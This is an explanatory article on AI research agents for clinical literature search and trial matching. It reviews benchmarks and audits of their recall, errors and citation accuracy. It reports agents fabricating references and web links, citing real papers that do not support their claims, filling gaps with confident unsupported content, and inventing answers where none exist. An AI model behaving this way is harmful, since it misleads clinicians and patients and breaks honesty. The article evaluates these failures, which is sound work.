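# AI research agents for clinical literature search and trial matching: accuracy and clinician trust

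## What a research agent does with a clinical question

A deep research agent uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer a question. It plans a search, reads many sources over several steps and writes a report with citations. Clinicians use these agents, and simpler medical search tools, to look for studies, recent case reports and open trials relevant to a particular patient.

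The number of papers and trials makes this hard to do by hand. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature, lists more than 36 million citations, according to Anthropic's *Using the PubMed Connector in Claude*. The library's trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, holds over 500,000 studies, according to Anthropic's *Using the ClinicalTrials.gov Connector in Claude*. It changes daily as trials open, fill and close. Practice guidelines summarize some of this research, but the committees that write them need time and large studies. For a patient with a rare problem, the only relevant published evidence may be a few case reports from the past year.

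An invented patient, a 67-year-old woman in Cleveland, has lung cancer that has spread. Her tumour has a mutation in the MET gene, called exon 14 skipping, that leaves a growth signal switched on for too long. A drug that blocks the MET protein controlled the disease for fourteen months. Then the tumour grew again, and a new biopsy showed a second MET mutation. She has also had radiation for tumours in the brain. Her oncologist wants to know what has worked in similar patients and whether any trial within driving distance would take her. The case is similar to those that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used in *DeepER-Med* to try out a medical research agent built at the US National Institutes of Health. Those cases came from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists review cancer cases and agree on options.

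### Memory, single-pass retrieval and multi-step agents

If the oncologist put her question to a general-purpose model with no search tool, the model would answer from what it learned in training. It would probably describe the standard drugs correctly, but it could have no information about a case report published after its training ended or a trial that closed last week. Any references it gave would also come from its training.

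In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for documents that match the question and gives the best-matching passages to the model, which writes its answer from them. Medical answer engines such as OpenEvidence work this way. A clinician types a question and within seconds gets a cited answer drawn from a collection of medical literature. The software searches only once, so if it misses the one useful case report, no later step will find it.

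A deep research agent searches repeatedly, basing each search on what the earlier ones found. In *Deep Research Agents*, Wong, Ong and colleagues (2026) put a typical run at 5 to 30 minutes, compared with seconds to a few minutes for single-pass tools. They still call the agents an incremental step. They consider the layer that coordinates planning, retrieval and tool use to be new, but the underlying model still generates probable text from fetched passages and has the same weaknesses as before. That seems right about the architecture, but it understates the practical difference for the Cleveland patient, whose evidence is scattered across a few reports and registry entries that no single query is likely to find.

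Product names don't reliably show which of these tools is running. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes one product with both a quick cited search and a deep research mode. Wang and colleagues classify OpenEvidence as a deep research platform. A test result for "ChatGPT" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which mode was tested.

### From the question to the report

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a research agent's work to three actions: searching the web, fetching a page, and stopping. At each turn, the model picks one based on the question and everything gathered so far. Yu and colleagues sorted the mistakes in several agents' logs by step. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* for six agents on 100 questions that they had picked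 or altered to make agents fail. Neither team used specifically medical questions, and newer models have since overtaken the ones Yu and colleagues ran. Both teams' counts help show where agents go wrong, but they don't estimate how often a clinician would meet each fault.

The agent starts with a sentence or two from a busy doctor. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Deep research*, an intermediate model asks follow-up questions, then rewrites the question and the replies into a fuller brief. When Wong and colleagues asked about markers that predict response to immunotherapy, the agent asked about the cancer type and which markers to cover. For the Cleveland patient, a good follow-up would ask which drugs she has already had. The agent works from the brief for the rest of the run. If the brief omits her brain tumours, the agent may list trials that exclude people with brain tumours, and every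 entry on the list will look sound. OpenAI's research model has no clarification step when software calls it through the API, so a hospital that builds its own tool on it has to add one.

Next the agent splits the brief into smaller questions. *Deep Research*, a 2025 survey of such systems, distinguishes parallel plans, whose parts can run at the same time, sequential plans, where each part depends on the one before, and tree-shaped plans, which try several routes and drop the poor ones. The oncologist's question needs a partly sequential plan, because the agent must find out which drugs still act on the mutated protein before it can look for trials of them. Splitting seems to help, as Wang and colleagues' system correctly answered 79.2% of 500 yes, no or maybe research questions with sub-questions and 74.4% without them.

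A plan can also omit conditions from the user's question. Zhan and colleagues found that agents neglected between 4% and 28% of these conditions, depending on the system. Here, a reader would notice if the agent dropped "within driving distance", but a hurried reader might not notice if it dropped "after a MET inhibitor has failed".

A search takes a query and returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short extracts (snippets). A registry query is more structured. The software submits a condition, a place and a recruitment status, and gets back trial records with a registration number, site contacts and eligibility criteria, which set out who can and cannot take part. A later section covers how systems compare those criteria with a patient's record. Wording matters a great deal in both kinds of query. The patient's first alteration may appear in print as MET exon 14 skipping, as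 METex14, or as a string like c.3026_3028+1del, the form used in the laboratory report for one of Wang and colleagues' cases. A query with one name can miss a paper that uses another. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by looking up terms in a medical knowledge graph, a database of linked concepts, and using what they find to widen the query.

Yu and colleagues found that poor queries were the most common fault on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search puzzles, occurring in 47 of 100 tasks for one model and 41 for the other. Some agents also searched the general web when a specialised database would have served better. That mistake could be serious in a search for trials, because a hospital's news page may still describe a trial as open long after the registry has marked it closed.

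The agent then requests a page by its address and receives the page's text, only an abstract, or an error message. Sometimes it never opens the page and works from the search snippet, which Yu and colleagues call surface-level skimming. Larger systems divide this work among several agents. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which an orchestrator issues tasks, each with a search query and a note on what to look for. Reader agents extract snippets with their citations, an aggregator merges these into a short report for each task, and a writer builds the final document from the reports. Each hand-over shortens the text, so a case report of a patient who responded for six weeks on a reduced dose can reach the writer as "responded". Wang and colleagues warn of conclusions assembled from repeatedly compressed paraphrases.

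The agent uses what it has read to choose its next query, which gives it an advantage over single-pass retrieval but also lets an early mistake affect later searches. Suppose a reader agent mistakes a result in cultured cells for a response in a patient. The agent then searches for trials of that drug and finds real ones with valid registration numbers, so checking the trials would not reveal the mistake. Zhan and colleagues found that in Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to later errors arose in the first third of the run. But in the five systems whose planning they could observe, fewer than 2% of planned steps rested on an earlier false claim. The fault therefore looks rare, but it is hard to detect from the finished report, which is all that most clinicians will read.

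Models differ widely in when they stop searching. On another set of 100 search tasks, Yu and colleagues judged that GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75, while MiroThinker-30B, an open model trained for long searches, did so in one. MiroThinker's usual problem was continuing with bad queries or overlooking evidence it had already fetched.

By this point the agent may have far more text than it can use, so it has to leave some out. Zhan and colleagues measured two tendencies that matter for rare diseases. Agents drew mostly on what they had found early, even when later searches returned better material, and they favoured evidence that many pages repeated. Among groups of passages in the top quarter for relevance, the agents left out 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, and all six systems left out small groups more often. The ten-point gap is modest, and the large groups were very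 slightly more relevant, but the tendency could matter for a lone case report, which is about the smallest group possible. Wang and colleagues noticed a related problem in their own system, where older, highly cited studies sometimes crowded out newer findings. For the Cleveland patient, an agent could write a page on the first-line drugs she has already exhausted and a line, or nothing, on the two reports about her new mutation.

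An agent can also introduce errors when it writes the report. When evidence runs short, the model can fill the gap from memory and sound just as confident. Yu and colleagues found such unsupported content in 80 of 100 reports from one open-source agent and 25 of 100 from another. The second agent more often strayed from the assignment, in 51 reports, as the gathered text grew and the original instructions had less influence on its output.

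Agents also struggle with questions whose correct answer is "none". Zhan and colleagues altered 25 solvable questions until nothing satisfied all the conditions, then counted how often each agent reported that no answer existed. Google's agent never did so correctly, and OpenAI's did 28% of the time. The two highest-scoring agents, at 72% and 80%, were so cautious that they failed every answerable question in the same test. Some patients have no suitable open trial, and an agent that always produces one is worse than useless to them, since the family may spend weeks pursuing it.

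### References that a model writes and references that software copies

The last step is adding citations, which systems do in one of two ways. In some systems, the language model generates the reference one likely word at a time, as it does the rest of the text. This can produce a fabricated citation, in which the author, journal and year are each plausible but the publication does not exist. In other systems, software copies the reference from a database record without using the model. A PubMed record, for example, contains the title, authors, date and a unique number. Wang and colleagues' system works this way, taking its references directly from PubMed or ClinicalTrials.gov.

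A product with search access may still compose its links itself instead of copying them from pages it has found. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web links in answers from ten search-equipped systems and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of all links were dead and had no record there, so they had probably never existed. Every dead link from four OpenAI models with web search was of this kind, as expected if the models compose addresses themselves. By contrast, most dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent pointed to pages that had once existed. Rao and colleagues suspect that some agents combine the addresses of pages they have read into new ones, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has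 visited, but they could not check either idea without access to the systems' internals.

A reference copied from a database proves that the paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it (citation support), because a model still wrote that sentence and chose which record to attach. Zhan and colleagues observed agents citing the wrong document for a claim that another document they had retrieved did support. A clinician who clicks through to a genuine PubMed page therefore still has to check whether the paper supports the claim.

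### Paywalls and hidden rankings

These tools can't read the full text of much of the literature. PubMed supplies abstracts for most papers, but full texts come only from the free archive PubMed Central, which has about 8 million, compared with PubMed's 36 million citations. For other articles, according to Anthropic, its PubMed tool returns the abstract and other basic details, where available, with a link. Wong and colleagues list dependence on open-access material among the main limits of current agents. An abstract may report that two of nine patients responded but not whether either had the Cleveland patient's second mutation, which the paper would give in a table behind the paywall. Websites also block automated visitors. In Yu and colleagues' BrowseComp runs, blocked pages accounted for 392 of 4,666 steps.

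Subscriptions and connected databases can widen access, though unevenly. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* cautions that members of the same workspace may not all have access to the same provider's content. Two oncologists in one hospital could then ask the same question and get reports based on different papers, with no explanation of the difference.

Ranking is even harder to inspect. A search system orders the candidates before a model reads anything, and vendors seldom disclose how. On its help page for clinicians, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT picks its sources automatically, depending on the question. Wong and colleagues object that nobody can reproduce a search whose definition of "most relevant" is secret, and they expect English-language work from Western countries to rank higher because it dominates the web. In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) announced a partial remedy, a feature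 that grades the strength of the evidence cited under each answer. This helps doctors weigh the papers they see, but tells them nothing about those that ranked too low to appear.

### Precision and recall

Two measures separate these failures. Precision is the share of returned items that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the tool returned. Suppose 50 relevant papers exist on a question, and a tool returns 20, of which 18 are relevant:

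- precision = 18 / 20 = 90%
- recall = 18 / 50 = 36%

The doctor who reads this list will think well of it, because only two papers are irrelevant and she can see which two. She cannot tell from the list that it omits 32 other relevant papers. A cruder search that returned 500 papers, 48 of them relevant, would have a recall of 96% and a precision under 10%. Systematic reviewers accept that trade-off because they have months to work and a duty to be complete, but a clinician between appointments doesn't have time to sort through 500 papers.

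Agents appear to lean towards the first pattern. Wong and colleagues cite a study of literature screening in radiology in which the agents from OpenAI and Google had high precision but only moderate recall. Most of the faults above, including early stopping, narrow queries, paywalls and a preference for repeated evidence, also leave things out, and this can happen even when every remaining item is good. These omissions hardly matter for background reading on a common disease, since the missing papers mostly agree with the ones the doctor has. They matter more when a doctor is looking for a trial for one woman in Cleveland, because the agent may have missed a trial she could join.

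Recall is also harder to measure than precision. A reader can check whether the 20 papers an agent returned are relevant, but measuring recall requires knowing that there were 50 relevant papers to find.

### What clinicians can get at the end of 2026

Several companies now offer such tools to clinicians, often free. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians is free for verified US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a plugin, added on 1 September, that queries nine official sources directly, including PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov. Individual clinicians in the US can install it. The same release let organisations such as hospitals, but not individual clinicians, link ChatGPT to patient records in Epic, a widely used record system. This might spare the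 oncologist from retyping her patient's history and leaving out details.

Anthropic released Claude for Healthcare in January 2026 with a connection to PubMed and, for life science companies, one to the trial registry (Fortune, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*, 2026). The PubMed connection is free to every Claude user.

OpenEvidence competes for the same doctors with a product made only for medicine. In September it released three new models, free to US clinicians (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). On 3 December it offered every US hospital free integration with the hospital's electronic records, which Hughes (2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*) thought could set the company apart in a crowded market. Clinicians can also use general deep research agents from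 Google and Perplexity, which are open to anyone.

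## Tests against known answers and published reviews

Some test makers write questions with one short answer that anyone can check. Others check how much a tool can reproduce of finished expert work, such as a systematic review or a chapter of a reference book. Neither method suits the Cleveland patient's question, because it has no known answer. For questions like hers, researchers have to ask specialists to judge the answers. Wang and colleagues did this, and their experts rated their system highly accurate in 77 of 100 cases, against 69 for the best rival.

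### Questions with one right answer

Chen, Moreira and colleagues (2025) built the questions in *MedBrowseComp* from HemOnc.org, a free wiki where physicians record cancer drug regimens and the trials that tested them. They kept 121 trials, each with a single PubMed paper, so that every question would have one answer. They matched the drugs to the Orange Book, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) list of approved drugs and their patents, and added share prices for the companies that sell them. They wrote five questions for each trial, one at each of five depths, for a total of 605.

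A question's depth is the number of facts an agent has to find in sequence, each depending on the last. One of the longest questions starts from a trial's registration number. The agent must work out which drug combination did better, pick the ingredient whose name starts with E, find the company that most recently won FDA approval for it, and give that company's stock ticker and its opening share price on the day of approval. A mistake at any step makes the answer wrong, so an agent that got each step right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would correctly answer only 33% (0.8⁵) of five-step questions.

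GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, compared each answer with the answer key. Deep research products were too awkward or too expensive to run on all 605 questions, so in April and May 2025 the team tested them on 50, ten at each depth. Two researchers graded this subset by hand, occasionally giving half marks. They agreed with each other every time and with GPT-4.1 mini 98% of the time.

| Steps | OpenAI deep research (o3) | Google deep research (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Perplexity deep research | o3 with ordinary search |
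|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 50 | 25.5 | 24.5 | 20 | 19 |

The scores are counts out of 50, so the best, 25.5, is 51%. Repeated searching clearly helped. OpenAI's o3 rose from 19 to 25.5 when it ran as a deep research agent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 14 to 24.5. Every agent got full marks on the one-step questions, but the best got only 15.5 on the other 40, or 39%. With ten questions at each depth, one answer changes the score at that depth by ten percentage points, which is probably why OpenAI's agent did better at four steps than at three. The drop from one step to five is too large to be due to chance.

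Scores on the full set of 605 questions are harder to interpret because the right answer to many of the deeper questions is "not applicable". A system that had found nothing could score well by giving that answer. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a model with ordinary search, scored 7% on two-step questions and 58% on four-step questions. It was right on 70 of the 82 four-step questions whose answer was "not applicable" and on none of the 39 that had a real answer. When Chen and colleagues dropped the "not applicable" questions, the best search-equipped model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 24.5% of the rest correctly.

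Some of the failures would matter in a clinic. One agent used up its search allowance confirming details of the trial and had no searches left for the last step. Another took a date from press releases instead of the official one in the Orange Book. Chen and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an agent that operates a web browser through clicks and screenshots, asking it for the PubMed number of the paper that reported a given trial. It got 12% right. It often returned a valid number for a plausible but different paper, an error that a doctor would notice only by reading the paper. Its score rose to 43% when it started from HemOnc.org's home page. A clinician who names a good starting source in the request might get a similar benefit, though Chen and colleagues did not try this with deep research agents.

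*MedResearcher-R1* (2025) describes an agent with a much smaller model, trained on about 2,100 practice searches, that scored 27.5 of 50, only two more than OpenAI's agent. The developers' experiments with removing one part at a time are more informative. Without its tool for searching PubMed, drug databases and trial registries, the agent scored 23.1. It scored 23.0 when the developers built its practice questions only from common medical terms, which suggests that practice on rare terms helps.

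Later scores on the same test look surprisingly similar. *MedXIAOHE* (2026), from ByteDance's medical team, reports 29 for the team's own model, 26 for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These are probably also counts out of 50, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost exactly 25 as a deep research product in 2025. That would make the best result 58%. ByteDance ran its competitors' models itself, so the set-up may partly explain GPT-5.2's low score. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports scores of 55.71 for Seed1.8 and 56.74 for Kimi-K2.5, two large general-purpose models, on a separate medical search test that its developers wrote for their own agent.

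Agents have improved much more at general web browsing. Chen and colleagues modelled their test on BrowseComp, a set of search puzzles on which OpenAI's leading models scored under 10% without search tools in early 2025. In August 2026, OpenRouter, which sells access to many vendors' models, measured Claude Opus 5 at 89.0% on BrowseComp with up to 25 rounds of searching. An agent that good would very probably also score above 58% on the medical questions, so the 2025 table is probably out of date.

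Chen and colleagues say that each question mirrors a clinically meaningful search, which is hard to accept for the questions about opening share prices. The test measures whether an agent can follow a chain of facts across several databases. Part of the Cleveland patient's search has that form, but in the test every link is a settled fact with one official source.

### Writing a reference entry from scratch

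Deep research agents normally write long documents, a skill that short-answer tests don't measure. In *MedProbeBench*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 systems on a task they call guideline writing. They used 50 entries from the World Health Organization's (WHO's) classification of tumours, the reference work that defines and names cancers, as the standard. Each system got a tumour's name, a list of section headings and a format, and had one attempt to write the whole entry.

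A language model then broke both the WHO entry and the system's entry into single claims. The WHO entries contained 5,133, of which 2,203 had a reference. Liu and colleagues scored the claims and references in three ways:

- Task success rate is the share of the WHO entry's claims that also appear in the system's entry, so it is a form of recall.
- Search effectiveness is 0.6 × (share of the WHO entry's references that the system also found) + 0.4 × (number of references the system gave, relative to the WHO entry's number, capped at 1).
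- Factual consistency is the share of linked claims for which a cited page opens and deals with the same specific topic as the claim.

They combined these with marks that GPT-4.1 gave for completeness, depth, adherence to medical standards and usefulness.

The best system, an open-source agent called MiroThinker-v1.5-pro, scored 0.631 out of 1 overall and reproduced 45% of the WHO claims. OpenAI's o4-mini deep research reproduced 44%, and GPT-5.2 with ordinary search reproduced 35%. Six of the seven deep research agents scored higher overall than all ten models with search, which is decent evidence that the extra rounds of searching help with long documents. The seventh, Tongyi DeepResearch, ranked last among the 17 systems.

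The search effectiveness formula gives credit for the number of references as well as for matching the WHO's, which makes the reference scores look better than they are. MiroThinker had the highest score, 0.496. If it gave as many references as the WHO did, it earned 0.4 for quantity alone, and the remaining 0.096, out of a possible 0.6, means it found 16% of the WHO's references. If it gave fewer, it found a larger share, but at most half.

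The name "factual consistency" is misleading because the check tests only whether the source and the claim concern the same topic. MiroThinker scored 0.960 and Baichuan-M3-Plus, a medical model with search, scored 0.971, but a claim would pass even if the cited paper contradicted it, as long as the paper was about the right tumour. A false claim that appears nowhere in the WHO entry would also pass if it linked to something on the subject. Despite its high score, Baichuan-M3-Plus covered only 28% of the WHO claims. A stricter audit is needed to find out whether sources support the sentences that cite them.

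Average coverage across all systems was 28.8% for claims about disease mechanisms, 22.2% for claims that distinguish a tumour from its look-alikes, and 19.2% for claims about treatment. Liu and colleagues conclude that the systems are weak on treatment. I doubt that the test can show this, since none of the 20 section headings is for treatment. The WHO entries mention treatment in passing, and a system could write a sound paragraph about it without making the same points. The evidence of weakness on look-alikes is more convincing, because the entries have a section on telling them apart.

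Three senior medical experts also marked 40 of the generated entries. They gave higher marks than GPT-4.1 did but ranked the entries in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.75), so GPT-4.1's marks are reasonable for comparing systems.

### Repeating a published review

A systematic review sets rules for which studies qualify, searches several databases, and extracts data from every study that meets the rules. Its list of included studies can serve as an answer key for testing AI agents on the same task.

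Loke and colleagues tested deep research agents from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google, along with the general-purpose agent Manus, against a published review of risk factors for myopia (short-sightedness). Wong and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that study, summarize the results. OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents could find studies that met the review's criteria, and their descriptive data were generally accurate. When the researchers asked for summary tables of the included studies, the tables often had omissions or invented content. No agent carried out a genuine meta-analysis.

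A meta-analysis pools the numerical results of separate studies into one estimate, and it punishes omissions heavily. In the simplest version, each study's result gets a weight of 1 / (standard error)², so precise studies count for more. Suppose three studies report effects of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the same scale, with standard errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Their weights are 100, 25 and 4:

- all three studies: (100 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6) / 129 = 0.25
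- without the first: (25 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6) / 29 = 0.43

An agent that missed one of the three studies, or copied its standard error wrongly from a table, would report an effect 70% too large. The same mistake would affect a written summary much less, because "all the studies found an effect" would still be true. This may partly explain why the agents were passable at describing studies but failed at pooling their results.

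Wong and colleagues also cite the radiology study in which agents searched with high precision but only moderate recall. The study also tested ordinary language models on the narrower task of deciding from a title and abstract whether a paper belonged in a review. They rejected most irrelevant papers (high specificity), but their sensitivity, or recall, varied by model. Both kinds of system therefore tended to err by leaving out relevant papers.

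### Six chat tools against PubMed

The fullest comparison with an ordinary PubMed search is a study by librarians, *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026). It was published in October 2026, but the librarians collected their data in August and September 2024, before OpenAI launched its deep research agent in February 2025. They tested five general chat tools and one medical answer engine, OpenEvidence, mostly using free versions. Most of the underlying models now have successors, so the figures are a 2024 baseline and don't show how the same brands perform today.

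Thirteen librarians from ten Massachusetts institutions tested the tools, with four to seven trying each one in a session. They used two prompts. One asked for peer-reviewed articles about "teach-back" at hospital discharge, a method in which patients repeat their instructions in their own words. The other asked for "real" peer-reviewed articles on low-bacteria diets for people with weakened immunity, and the diets' effect on sepsis or length of stay. After the first answer, each librarian asked for more articles three times, or twice with OpenEvidence, because its free version allowed no more. The librarians then tried to trace every citation. Two of them judged whether each real paper was relevant, with a third to break ties. For comparison, they ran one simple PubMed search on each topic, like one a beginner might type.

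| Tool | Fabricated citations, counting repeats | Fabricated share, counting each citation once | Results to screen per relevant paper | Consistency between users (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 125 of 177 | 81% | 6.2 | 21 |
| Gemini | 97 of 153 | 72% | 3.7 | 24 |
| Copilot | 84 of 202 | 73% | 4.7 | 32 |
| Claude | 37 of 138 | 40% | 1.8 | 50 |
| Perplexity | 10 of 334 | 6.5% | 1.1 | 63 |
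| OpenEvidence | none | 0% | 1.0 | 87 |
| PubMed | none | 0% | 3.3 | 100 |

Fabrications make up a larger share when each distinct citation is counted once, because the tools repeated real papers far more often than invented ones. Every invented title looked relevant, so a reader could not spot the fakes by skimming.

In Ettien and colleagues' counts for the teach-back question, Copilot and Gemini fabricated a larger share of their citations when asked for more in 2024, although the researchers judged that a tool's fabrication rate stayed about the same however often they asked. Copilot's first answers contained 30 real citations and no fabricated ones, and its second answers contained 17 real and 18 fabricated. Gemini went from 3 fabrications among 19 citations in the first round to 20 among 27 in the third. The tools probably ran out of papers they could find and kept supplying references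 anyway.

Of the real papers each chat tool cited, between 78% (Copilot) and 100% (OpenEvidence) were relevant. Two plain PubMed searches returned 134 papers, of which 41 (31%) were relevant. Claude found 43 relevant papers and Perplexity found 42, but Perplexity needed 44 prompts. The chat tools gave about five citations at a time, whatever the topic. Ettien and colleagues worry that this makes every subject seem to have only a handful of papers.

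The sources also found different papers. PubMed returned 31 relevant papers that no chat tool found, and Claude returned 21 that nothing else did. Claude found 43 relevant papers in total, none of them among PubMed's 31, so at least 74 relevant papers existed on the two topics. Claude therefore found at most 58% of them, Perplexity at most 57% and PubMed at most 55%. The true percentages are lower, because the other tools added papers of their own and there were surely some that nobody found. The chat tools' percentages are also inflated because they pool the results of several librarians, who each asked up to four times on each topic.

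Ettien and colleagues conclude that chat tools could not replace PubMed for thorough searches but might be enough for someone who wants a few articles. That seems fair for 2024, though the comparison put PubMed at a disadvantage. The librarians deliberately kept their searches simple, and they expect that an expert's search would have found many of the papers the simple ones missed.

### Whether a second search gives the same papers

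The last column of the table measures how consistently a tool gave the same papers to librarians who typed the same prompt. For each real citation, Ettien and colleagues calculated the percentage of librarians who received it, then averaged these percentages. Every paper on the list reached at least one librarian, so with six librarians the lowest possible score is one in six, or about 17. ChatGPT's 21 therefore means that most of its real papers turned up for only one librarian.

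Some of the variation arose because the librarians used different versions of the same product, and the team warns against reading the scores as precise. OpenEvidence did best. All five people who tried it got the same six articles on the diet question, though it scored 73 on teach-back.

Researchers can publish a PubMed query in a paper's methods section, and another team can run it again and get the same list, apart from newer additions. Systematic reviewers depend on this. With an AI agent, two oncologists researching the same patient could bring different papers to the tumour board by chance alone, just as they could if their journal subscriptions differed.

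Deep research agents might be more consistent from one run to the next because they search many times before answering, or less consistent because an early difference can send the whole run in another direction. Chen's team and Liu's ran each system only once per question, so their tests with answer keys don't show how much a second run would have changed the results.

### Rare diseases and single case reports

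Developers have reported scores on rare diseases. *DEEPMED Search* (2026) reports an accuracy of 76.43% for an open-source medical research agent on the rare-disease part of MedR-Bench, a set of patient cases. On RareBench, another rare-disease test, ByteDance's team scored its own model at 46.79, GPT-5.2 Thinking at 42.19 and Gemini 3.0 Pro at 41.00. But both tests require a diagnosis, which a model can sometimes give from memory. The Cleveland patient already has her diagnosis, and her oncologist still needs the two or three reports about people with the same second mutation. None of the MedBrowseComp questions, the WHO entries, the myopia review or the librarians' prompts tested whether a tool could find reports like these.

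A case report from last month is hard to find because it has only one record in PubMed and no citations. A large trial appears in press releases, reviews, guidelines and the reference lists of later papers, so an agent may still find it after a badly worded first query. Inconsistent mutation names, paywalls and agents' tendency to give more weight to repeated evidence make new case reports even harder to find.

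Even an agent that found every report would have trouble weighing them. Suppose doctors in different hospitals have tried the same drug in ten patients with the same mutation, and the tumour shrank in two. The doctors publish the two successes because they are interesting, but the other eight cases never become papers. A perfect search then finds two reports, both of responses, and the true response rate of 20% looks like 100%. An agent that writes "both published patients responded" has cited its sources accurately but still misled the reader. A careful specialist would discount the reports heavily, ask whether the patients had radiation at the same time, and perhaps phone the doctors who wrote them to ask how many others they had treated.

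The same scarcity makes a test difficult to build. A published review can't serve as the answer key because it would be older than the report, and a question detailed enough to single out one paper becomes a simple lookup. A workable test would take case reports published after a model's training ended, rewrite each as a short patient description in new words, and count how often the agent found the original. It would also need some patients with no matching report, to check whether the agent makes reports up.

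## Audits of the citations

Suppose an agent finds a case report that fits the Cleveland patient. It writes, "A patient with the same second mutation responded to this drug for eight months," and adds a reference. An auditor can check that reference at three levels:

- existence: whether anyone published such a paper
- details: whether the authors, title, journal and year match the published record
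- support: whether the paper contains what the sentence claims

A tool can cite only papers that exist and still cite ones that don't support its claims. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gives an example from a test of biomedical research agents. One agent wrote that mRNA vaccines remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, which is roughly correct, and named the right trial. But the PubMed number it attached belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. An audit that checked only existence would have passed this citation, and few audits cover all three levels.

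### Whether the paper exists

Fabrication is most common when a model writes references from memory. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested this in neurocritical care. They asked each of three general-purpose models, with web search switched off, for exactly ten peer-reviewed references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics. The prompt told the models not to invent any.

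Two specialists, who did not know which model had written which reference, looked for all 300 in PubMed, Google Scholar and other databases. They scored each from 0 to 3. A 0 meant fully accurate, a 1 meant a small slip such as a misspelt author or wrong page, a 2 meant a wrong title, author, journal or year, and a 3 meant that no such publication existed. The two specialists gave the same score to 286 of the 300. Each model supplied 100 references:

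| Model | Fully accurate | Real paper, wrong details | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 | 31 | 42 | 27 |
| Grok-4 | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| All 300 | 135 (45%) | 80 (27%) | 85 (28%) |

Seifi and Seyfi used the ordinary paid websites because most clinicians use them. But a clinician would get these results only with search switched off. They also asked for exactly ten recent references, so a model that has learned only six would have to come up with four more. The figures measure what models produce from memory alone in 2026, and they would overstate the problem in a product that searches.

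The models left out the PubMed number or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) more often when the paper did not exist. Based on Seifi and Seyfi's percentages, about 45% of the references without an identifier were fabricated, compared with about 20% of those with one. A missing identifier is therefore only a weak warning sign, and DeepSeek-V3 gave identifiers for all eight references it fabricated.

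Fabricated citations are more common on obscure topics. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders and fabricated 4 of 68 citations on major depression (6%), 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder (28%) and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder (29%), probably because its training data included far more text about depression. A second MET mutation after an inhibitor has failed is a more obscure topic than any of these disorders.

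Tools that take references from a database do much better. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and checked all 4,979 references it returned. They confirmed no fabrications and found attribution errors in three abstracts. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/n, which here is 3 / 4,979, or about 0.06%. References in the same answer are not fully independent, so the real limit is somewhat higher, but the rate is clearly very low. The librarians who tested OpenEvidence in 2024 also found no fabrications.

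Most of the references were recent and had a high impact, but this helps little when a patient depends on case reports. Lotan and colleagues did not assess whether the references support what OpenEvidence wrote.

A smaller test shows that a model can avoid fabricating citations but still give ones too vague to check. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* covers surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. Reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39, and ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but reviewers could fully verify only 3 of its 40 citations, because 34 mentioned a guideline without saying which document.

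Checking that a cited PubMed number exists can miss citations to irrelevant papers. Saqlain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, gave two small Google models 100 expert-written biomedical claims and asked them to say whether the literature supported each one, citing PubMed numbers. Without a search tool, the models cited 335 numbers, 327 of which belonged to real papers. Another model, acting as judge, rated only 3 of those 327 papers relevant to the claim. For a claim about the regulation of immune signalling molecules, one model cited a paper on the proper eyeglasses for children.

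PubMed's numbering probably explains most of this. The numbers run roughly in sequence and most are in use, so a number picked at random would usually belong to some paper. Similarly, in the psychiatric test, GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of its fabricated citations, and 21 of the DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

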